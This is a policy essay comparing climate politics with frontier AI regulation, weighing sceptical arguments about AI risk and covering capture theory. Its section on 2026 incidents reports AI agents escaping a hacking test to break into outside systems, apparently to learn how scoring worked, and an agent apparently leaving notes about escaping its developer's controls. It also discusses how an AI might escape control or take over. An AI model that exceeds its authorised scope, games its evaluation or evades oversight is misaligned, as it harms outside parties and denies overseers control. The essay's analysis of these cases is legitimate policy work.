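*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a fight between two kinds of owners. Some own things that worsen climate change, such as oil fields, and would lose money if governments cut emissions. Others own things that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Owners fight hardest when they can't easily sell what they have or use it for something else. A bank can sell its oil shares quickly, but an oil company can't easily find another use for a refinery, and a coal miner who retrains may end up in a lower-paid job.

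They call the conflict "existential politics" when an owner could entirely lose something of central importance. This explains behaviour that free-riding does not. A free-rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but Saudi Arabia has tried to undermine the scientific report behind the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, as one would expect of a country whose oil would lose value if anyone cut emissions.

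The two sides are also unequal. The five largest private oil companies spend over $200 million a year on climate lobbying, according to Colgan and colleagues. *Existential Politics*, the University of Toronto's summary of a later book by Jessica Green, says that fossil fuel owners stand to lose trillions of dollars, while owners of green assets are fewer and politically weaker. The balance can shift over time with the number of wind farms, whose owners have a reason to defend climate policy, and coal plants, whose owners have a reason to attack it.

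SB 53 doesn't threaten the existence of any AI company, so on this theory we should expect companies to bargain over its details, as they did, and then accept it. The ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed is different, because investors put money into OpenAI and Anthropic expecting much more powerful models. A data centre is easier to reuse than a refinery, since it can run existing models or ordinary cloud services if a law stops the training of larger ones. Share prices would still fall, and the sums are large. The chip maker Nvidia alone is worth more than $5 trillion, according to Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future.

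As investors commit more money on the assumption that nobody will restrict training, a later restriction would cost them more, so rules that limit training should become harder to pass each year. Support for regulation could also grow, because banks, power companies and insurers have a lot to lose from AI-assisted hacking and are wealthy and well organised. If they started to lobby for frontier safety rules, their role would be similar to that of coastal property owners in climate politics.

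### Party cues and organised doubt

McCright and Dunlap emphasise what voters hear. They write that in the early 1990s conservative foundations and think tanks, some with money from oil and coal companies, began a campaign against climate science that promoted a few dissenting scientists. Journalists who gave both sides equal space made the science look more disputed than it was. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders took up the same claims, and Republican voters gradually followed.

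The evidence comes from ten yearly Gallup polls between 2001 and 2010. The gap between the parties' supporters was larger among people who understood climate change well, when it should have been smaller if the disagreement came from some of them knowing too little.

| How well people said they understood global warming | Democrats who said its effects had begun | Republicans who said so | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
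| Less than very well | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Very well | 79% | 37% | 42 points |

People rated their own understanding, so some of the difference may come from strong partisans overrating theirs. But the pattern is similar for education. Democrats with a college degree were 19 points more likely than other Democrats to say the effects had begun, while for Republicans the difference was only 5 points.

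If AI follows the same path as climate policy, the party gap should be widest among people who follow AI closely, and it should grow as voters learn where their leaders stand. Pollsters could check the first prediction now by asking people how well they understand AI. Today's small gaps may therefore widen, because in September 2026 most Republicans did not know that Trump put innovation ahead of safety.

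The history of climate policy also suggests that a partisan fight can continue after the businesses that helped start it have withdrawn. After the Kyoto conference, many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking climate science, but conservative activists were angry with them and carried on. Similarly, an agreement between AI companies and safety advocates might not end a party conflict over AI safety.

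### Whether rules cost less than forecast

Supporters of environmental rules often say that industry exaggerates their cost, and their favourite example is acid rain. A 1990 law required American power plants to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and let them buy and sell the permits. Industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton. The 1999 working paper by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson gives the price of a permit as $75 in 1997 and about $150 two years later. Part of the saving came from low-sulphur coal, which more plants could afford because rail transport had become cheaper. The comparison also uses the highest of the industry's forecasts, so it is a poor basis for judging forecasts in general.

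Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, looked at 28 rules and compared the forecasts with costs measured later. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. (In the working paper, which covered 25 rules, it was too high for 12 and too low for six.)

Harrington and colleagues found that rules often cost less in total than forecast because they achieved less than expected. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons of pollution at $500 a ton, for a total of $50 million. If companies remove only 70,000 tons at that price, the total is $35 million. The rule costs 30 per cent less than forecast, but the public also gets 30 per cent less than it was promised. For ordinary rules, forecasts of the cost per ton, or per other unit, were too high about as often as they were too low. They were consistently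 too high only for rules that used economic incentives, like the sulphur permits.

Agencies also overestimate costs for reasons that have nothing to do with pollution. They sometimes publish the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one, or soften a rule after estimating its cost. Officials correct forecasts that are too low because companies complain about them, but nobody complains about forecasts that are too high.

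This record doesn't justify reducing all AI cost estimates by a standard amount. None of the American frontier safety laws uses tradable permits or taxes, so the strongest finding doesn't apply to them. The cost of complying with these laws is mostly staff time, which could fall as companies reuse documents in several states or rise as more capable models become harder to test. The finding about softened rules is more relevant, because an estimate based on New York's original RAISE Act would have been too high for the law as amended. The record also gives some reason to doubt the trade associations that called the BIS estimate of 333 hours far too low, though a reporting rule for AI developers isn't much like a limit on pollution.

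These studies leave out indirect costs, such as discouraged investment. Economic models cited in the working paper suggest that the long-run cost of regulation to society is 30 to 50 per cent higher than the direct cost. If the direct cost came in 20 per cent below a $100 million forecast, it would be $80 million, but adding 40 per cent for indirect costs would bring the total to $112 million. The studies also leave out delay, which is probably the largest cost to a frontier developer.

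Anyone who discounts estimates of a rule's costs should also check the estimates of its benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a later set of reviews by Resources for the Future in which regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules by at least 25 per cent, and had underestimated the benefits of six. Governments also tend to underestimate the cost of their own projects, from railways to weapons, so a new federal office for testing AI models might well cost more than planned, even if companies spend less than expected on compliance.

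### Comparing the two problems feature by feature

Some features of frontier AI make rules easier to pass than climate policy, and others make them harder.

| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | Effect on AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nearly every business and household, directly or through prices | About five to eight developers | Easier |
| Existing capital | Power plants and refineries that last for decades | Data centres with other uses, and high share prices | Easier now, harder later |
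| How the harm arrives | Mostly gradually | Possibly in a single disaster | Uncertain |
| Agreement among experts | Strong on the cause of warming | Weak on the chance of catastrophe | Harder |
| Measuring the harm | Tons of emissions, which governments can price | No agreed unit | Harder |
| Warnings from the industry | Exxon denied the danger in public | Heads of leading companies warn of it in public | Easier, if people believe them |
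| Speed | Decades | Possibly a few years | Harder |

The most important difference between climate policy and AI safety regulation is probably the number of people who pay. Americans emit roughly 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year from burning fuel. A tax of $50 a ton would raise about $250 billion, or $735 a person. The government could give the money back, but drivers would still see the tax every time they bought petrol. By the earlier rough estimate, SB 53 costs the large developers $16 million a year, or about 5 cents per American, so its opponents can't easily campaign on household bills.

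A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so governments can tax each ton and let companies find the cheapest way to cut emissions. But two AI models trained with the same amount of computation may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on computation would penalise safe and dangerous training alike. AI safety rules have to rely on someone's judgement of a company's precautions. This makes them easier to attack as arbitrary and rules out the kind of permit trading that kept the cost of the acid rain programme low.

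Experts also disagree far more about AI than about climate change. By 2007 the United Nations' climate panel had called the evidence of warming "unequivocal". Even people worried about AI give very different estimates of the danger. Dahlgren cites Jonas Vollmer, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone and takes over at 20 per cent, and Buck Shlegeris, who puts the chance of a takeover at 40 per cent. The physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90 per cent if companies are allowed to release superintelligent systems without a regulator's approval. The estimates are of different events, but they show how little is settled. So opponents of AI safety rules don't need to manufacture doubt, and advocates can't fairly treat every sceptic like a scientist paid by an oil company.

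A sudden disaster can produce a law quickly. Congress passed an oil spill law in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. But rules on catastrophic risks are meant to prevent the first disaster. Advocates who predict a sudden turning point also take a political risk. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how climate campaigners treated 1.5°C of warming as the line between safety and failure, then had to explain that all was not lost when 2024 became the first full year above it. The essay warns against making the same mistake with artificial general intelligence, since there may be no single moment when AI becomes dangerous.

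De Simone's comparison with Exxon is only partly right. He says Exxon knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Campaigners therefore have no hidden warning to expose, but they can point out that OpenAI warned of the danger and still opposed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce it.

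The chemical company DuPont, which came to support the phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, may be a better comparison. According to the working paper, it held patents on several substitutes and may have hoped to win customers from its rivals. But the danger to the ozone layer was real. A company's self-interest is a reason to check its warnings, but it doesn't show that they are false.

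The slow pace of climate policy weakens the hopeful version of the analogy. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, and governments adopted the Paris Agreement 36 years later. According to Resources, some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within the next several years, so a slow accumulation of partial measures might come too late.

### Four lessons from energy policy

The article in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" and draws four lessons from energy and climate policy. Governments should adopt safeguards even if the chance of catastrophe is small, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about climate change in 2014. Companies should offer real benefits to the places where they build. Governments should put part of any enormous AI profits into a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway have done with oil money. Governments should also plan for workers who lose their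 jobs.

Only the advice about guardrails directly concerns frontier safety, and its record in climate policy is discouraging. Congress has never passed a carbon price, and many good climate policies remain unused, according to the article. Weitzman's reasoning may be sound, but it did not persuade the people who stood to lose from climate policy.

The other three lessons are about winning over such people, which Colgan and colleagues think climate campaigners neglected for too long. Some energy projects already offer local benefits. A large solar project in Indiana, which met strong opposition at first, now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and rent and lets animals graze beside its panels. AI companies have reason to do the same, since local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment, according to one estimate the article cites.

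A frontier safety bill that also created a new tax, a national fund or a basic income would raise questions on which the parties already disagree. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* warns against this kind of package. Safety rules could also inherit part of the party gap on climate change if voters come to think of AI mainly as an environmental issue. In Gallup's March poll, 46 per cent of adults worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, slightly more than the 44 per cent who worried that much about global warming. UPI (2026) reports that a majority of Democrats worried a great deal about data centres, while no more than 38 per cent of Republicans worried that much about any environmental problem in the poll.

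### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Governments have done too little about climate change, but critics of AI regulation can point to technologies that governments may have restricted too much.

American utilities cancelled orders for more than 100 nuclear reactors, most of them in the 1970s and early 1980s. New orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Stricter safety rules then added to the cost and delay. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, so some of the cancelled reactors would probably have saved lives.

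The regulators' share of the blame for this is still disputed, and France built a large nuclear industry under close state control. The comparison also fits some AI rules much better than others. A nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, whereas SB 53 lets a developer release a model without permission. Nuclear power is a more relevant warning about the federal FRONTIER Act, which provides for outside verifiers and emergency suspensions.

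Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops show that a restriction can last for decades with little evidence of harm. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. In the United States, modified varieties cover more than 90 per cent of the land planted with maize and soybeans. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no good evidence that modified foods were more dangerous to health than conventional ones.

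The restriction was easy to keep because few Europeans lost much by it. Shoppers saw no benefit in the modified crops, and many of the companies selling the seeds were American. Most companies covered by Europe's rules for frontier models are also American, but millions of people already use AI and would notice if a rule took it away. A disputed technology doesn't have to divide the parties. Modified food never became a party issue in the United States, where Pew found in 2016 that almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats thought it worse for health.

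Comparisons with other technologies help show what a rule can control. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and stresses the difference between physical and nonphysical assets. Inspectors can count uranium, but nobody can recall software once people have copied it. Frontier AI involves both kinds of asset, because training needs large numbers of chips in known buildings, while anyone can copy the weights of an open model. Rules should therefore work better before a release than after it. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the early history of nuclear weapons and biotechnology to argue that self-policing by experts is never enough. That is an argument for outside audits of the kind Illinois requires.

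### Which parts carry over

Climate politics is a better guide to some AI rules than to others. A disclosure law for a few developers has more in common with the Montreal Protocol than with a carbon tax, because it covers few companies and costs the public almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont could sell a safer chemical, while AI developers have no proven safe substitute for their most capable models. A long pause or a ban would be much more like climate policy, because it would threaten companies' survival, take something away from many users and raise the question of what China would do.

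The history of party cues on climate change applies to both kinds of rule. The gap between the parties' supporters grew from nothing to 35 points in ten years, and it was widest among voters who felt best informed. Advocates of AI safety rules therefore can't count on the present agreement between the parties' supporters to last. A law is more likely to survive the next change of government if both parties help to pass it before their leaders settle into opposite positions.

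## Whether the dangers are overstated

A safety law could be cheap and have support from both parties but still be pointless if the danger it addresses is small. Many opponents of AI safety rules say the danger is overstated, but they mean different things. Some doubt that AI could cause human extinction. Others doubt that it gives much help to terrorists, hackers or propagandists. A person could also accept both dangers but doubt that a particular law would reduce them. Evidence on one of these questions may not bear on the others. For example, even if chatbots turn out to give amateur biologists little help, an AI system might still escape its developer's control, and SB 53 might or might not prevent that.

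The fullest sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They think governments should handle AI-assisted crime mainly by strengthening existing defences, and they oppose limits on who may build powerful models. But they support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which make up most of SB 53.

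Sceptics usually argue that earlier alarms about AI proved false, that AI adds little to what people can already do, and that society will have time to adapt because it adopts new technology slowly. They conclude that strong rules would do more harm than good.

### Alarms that proved false

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but at first it released only the smallest version. Synced (2019) reports that the company held back the model's code and training data because it feared misuse, such as fake news stories. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI wrote in its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but could not be aware of every threat.

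The delay in releasing GPT-2 probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse, because several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part that year. So the worry about GPT-2 itself seems to have been wrong. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* also predicted that the problems of large models would grow, and this forecast has held up better. Covert foreign campaigns now increasingly use AI, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, a report on the 2026 American midterm elections.

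Forecasts about elections were more dramatic. In 2024 the World Economic Forum called AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that experts expected a flood of deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud that year, and it renews the warning a month before the midterms. The Cato Institute concludes that these fears did not come true in either 2024 or 2026.

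Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project counted almost 300 AI-generated political advertisements, which cost over $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in Michigan, won his Senate race despite one advertisement that showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Foreign influence campaigns had trouble reaching real voters. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles.

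This is good evidence against the forecast that fakes would disrupt an election, but weaker evidence that AI advertising has no effect. If AI advertisements gained a Republican candidate one percentage point and he still lost by six, nobody could detect the gain from the result. Many of the advertisements were deliberately absurd, but a Republican strategist told NHPR that by 2028 voters won't be able to tell AI advertisements from ordinary ones. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes in Singapore, told CNA that the larger harm may be a slow loss of trust, which election results can't measure.

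### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run by researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included finalists and semi-finalists from major debating competitions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

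Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the debaters moved opinion by about 8 points and AI moved it by about 13. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments did reliably better than AI. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 7 pence and AI by 21 pence.

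AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People in these experiments were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false, although Cato argues that voters are "quite discerning" about what they read.

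The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. If a campaign held such conversations with 2 per cent of voters and each moved by 1.9 points, average opinion among all voters would move by only 0.04 points. A campaign would also struggle to get unpaid voters to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median in the experiments on opinion. A company whose chatbot millions of people already consult wouldn't have this difficulty, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could decide which positions its models will argue for.

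The warning that AI would become highly persuasive has therefore come true, but as far as anyone can measure, the warning that it would swing elections has not. A false alarm should count more against people who were more confident in it. Someone who gives a disaster a 5 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, whereas a forecaster who called disruption likely in both 2024 and 2026 deserves less trust on the next election. But those failed forecasts are weak evidence about the risk from biological weapons, where the obstacles are different.

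### How much danger AI adds

The relevant measure of AI's danger is marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do without it. A criminal's ability to use AI doesn't show that AI makes the crime more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioweapons are a real risk and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they don't consider bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than it is an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already widely available online.

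The best public test of the claim that the dangers are overstated is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core of the process. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models, with some safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

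| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |

Experts had expected more than a quarter of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, but only one in 19 did. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and users trusted them less as the eight weeks went on.

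But the trial can't show that AI made no difference. There were only nine successes in all, so one or two more in either group would have changed the comparison. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The forecasters were wrong about how many people would succeed, but the trial doesn't rule out their prediction that AI would multiply success by 2.25. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

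The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have no effect, though they estimated an 85 per cent probability that it helps at least a little. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It fits with their finding that, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

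The trial is therefore good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not make novices ten times more capable in the laboratory. It can't rule out a doubling, and it didn't test people with scientific training, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. No one appears to have published a similar trial of 2026 models, so their effect on novices' laboratory work is unknown.

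A small multiplier can still matter when the harm is very large. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a novice causes an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and multiplying the chance by 1.4 adds 400, which would be worth preventing. But the example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policy. Keeping AI away from every novice would save at most 400 lives a year, while better screening of synthetic DNA orders would save 700 if it stopped half of all attempts, including those made without AI.

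### Whether society will have time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly because an invention changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work to use them. Factories gained little from electricity until almost 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

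The journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers could justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

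Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is computer security. For years, free programs have found flaws in software far faster than any person could. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favor defenders too in the long run, but they don't expect the change to be painless. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and today schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

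Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, suggest that defenders may have little time. In May 2026 its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that models were improving faster on its hacking tasks than the earlier trend implied. In September the institute reported on simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run before release with the company's hacking safeguards off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets it hadn't been assigned, through software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The simulations had no real defenders, so these figures don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a well-protected company.

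### The incidents of 2026

Real companies were also affected that year. In July, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. They broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. METR, which investigated with another research group, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

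Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a harmful program from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In these cases the reported harm was unauthorised access to computers, and no deaths or injuries were reported. On that evidence, the incidents were far smaller than a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

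Sceptics blame the companies rather than the machines. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She thinks talk of rogue machines excuses OpenAI and makes its products look powerful. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence, also warns against inflated claims.

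Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* takes the opposite view. Developers first train a model to predict text, then reward it for completing tasks such as coding and hacking. The article argues that these rewards teach the model to pursue success by whatever means worked in training, including means its developer never intended, and calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of this. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes about escaping the company's controls, apparently for later versions of itself. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish whether the notes were connected to the attack.

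Both accounts can be right. The test's poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company unrelated to their assignment. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the agents had anything like goals.

The incidents do weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They write that organisations won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that misreads its instructions will fail early and harmlessly. The systems at OpenAI and Anthropic failed early, during tests, but the failures still affected outsiders.

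Khlaaf's account also supports regulation. If a leading developer neglects basic precautions, a law could require it to take them or to let an auditor check whether it has. SB 53 may not have done much in this case, because its reporting duty mostly depends on injury and nobody was hurt. The federal FRONTIER Act would drop that condition.

### Doubts about extinction

To cause human extinction, an AI system would have to do much more than these agents did. It would have to keep running while people tried to shut it down, obtain the means to kill on a vast scale and overcome the defences of many countries. The 2026 incidents are evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers don't want, but they provide almost no evidence about these further steps.

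Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its developer's intentions a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it with asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also argue that estimates of the risk from AI have no sound basis. Insurers can count past car accidents, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen.

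Some people expect AI to become much more dangerous once it can improve itself without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 whose title says that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. It describes the evidence, two case studies, as early. This is evidence against an imminent takeover, but two cases can't show how long agents will remain unable to do this research.

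These arguments are a good reason to distrust precise estimates, including those that economists put into the models of extinction risk described earlier. They don't show that the risk is too small to matter. The asteroid comparison supports some regulation, because astronomers could resolve the doubt only by continuing to observe the asteroid. Audits and incident reports would give governments a similar way to learn about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policy to reduce uncertainty.

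They disagree with many safety advocates about what to do while the uncertainty lasts. In their view, a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that others can reasonably reject. Advocates can reply that waiting for agreement is also risky if the first clear evidence might be an irreversible disaster. This dispute is partly about values, so better forecasts alone wouldn't end it.

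### Whether strong rules would backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For instance, they would counter fraudulent emails by improving email filters and staff training, because a request for a persuasive message can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a thief. They prefer this approach to nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open models.

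"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI models, would be hard to enforce because the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. The paper also argues that it would reduce competition and make many businesses depend on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. If AI is a normal technology, these restrictions would do serious harm for little benefit, but some of them might be necessary if AI could escape human control.

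| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If advanced AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger computer security, screening of DNA orders | Helps | Helps, but may not be enough |
| Encouraging open models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Could put a dangerous system beyond recall |
| Licences for powerful models | Reduces competition and creates single points of failure | Might help governments contain the danger |

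The first two rows are attractive because a legislator can support them without deciding how dangerous AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay also lists auditing among the measures both sides agree on. Their argument therefore doesn't support opponents of SB 53 or Illinois's yearly audit, unless those opponents can show that the laws are badly designed.

The essay also gives three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 53 restricts very little, and a legislature passed it. The Commerce Department's order in June that made Anthropic suspend two models fits these signs much better because, without any new law, officials stopped a company from selling its products. Suspensions under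 the FRONTIER Act would fall somewhere in between, since they could precede any harm but Congress would have authorised them.

The objection that regulation burdens the wrong people applies mainly to misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack, a rule for developers restricts a company that didn't commit the crime. But if a developer's own agents break into another company during a test, the developer is directly responsible, so a rule about testing burdens the right party.

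Resilience costs AI companies nothing, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, but hospitals, schools and taxpayers would have to pay for better defences. It would also require many agencies and organisations to act together, which they admit the American government is bad at. Restricting a new model may also help the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. That short gap makes long-term restrictions look futile, but a hospital could use those months to repair its systems. They accept that early government access to models could help in this way.

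Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about restrictions that keep expanding. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, because criminals might use encryption. Courts and later administrations removed many of the limits, and online banking came to depend on the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask anyone who wants extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open models or require approval for every release. The Sanders–Casar bill sets only some of these limits, since its pause has an end point but the reach of its ban would depend on regulators.

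## Whether fear is used to expand regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions on AI will keep expanding. Other critics go further and say people exaggerate the danger on purpose. Some accuse AI companies of frightening legislators into passing rules that burden their rivals. Others accuse officials and campaigners of using fear to gain powers that later grow. A third group says a company's warnings are advertisements, because a product that alarms governments seems powerful.

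These accusations need different evidence. If a company has shaped a rule for its own benefit, the details of the rule should favour that company. If officials' powers are growing, the growth should be visible in successive laws and orders. A company's warning may be true even if it is also an advertisement, so the way to judge it is to test the product.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. A $10 million licence would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in sales, but it would stop most start-ups from entering the market.

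In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why self-serving rules often have respectable supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't need to cooperate or even meet. Politicians who voted for the ban could cite the Baptists' argument in public and benefit financially from the bootleggers' support.

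Sincere campaigners can still help others profit, as the Baptists did, and the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. The theory predicts which rules each group will support. Bootleggers should favour a ban on legal sales and oppose a police campaign against illegal sales, while Baptists should favour both.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, in which one group supports a regulation on moral grounds and another because it profits from it. On this view, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are large developers that can easily afford to comply. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), an article in the journal *AI & Society*, also argues that safety rules have enormous potential for capture.

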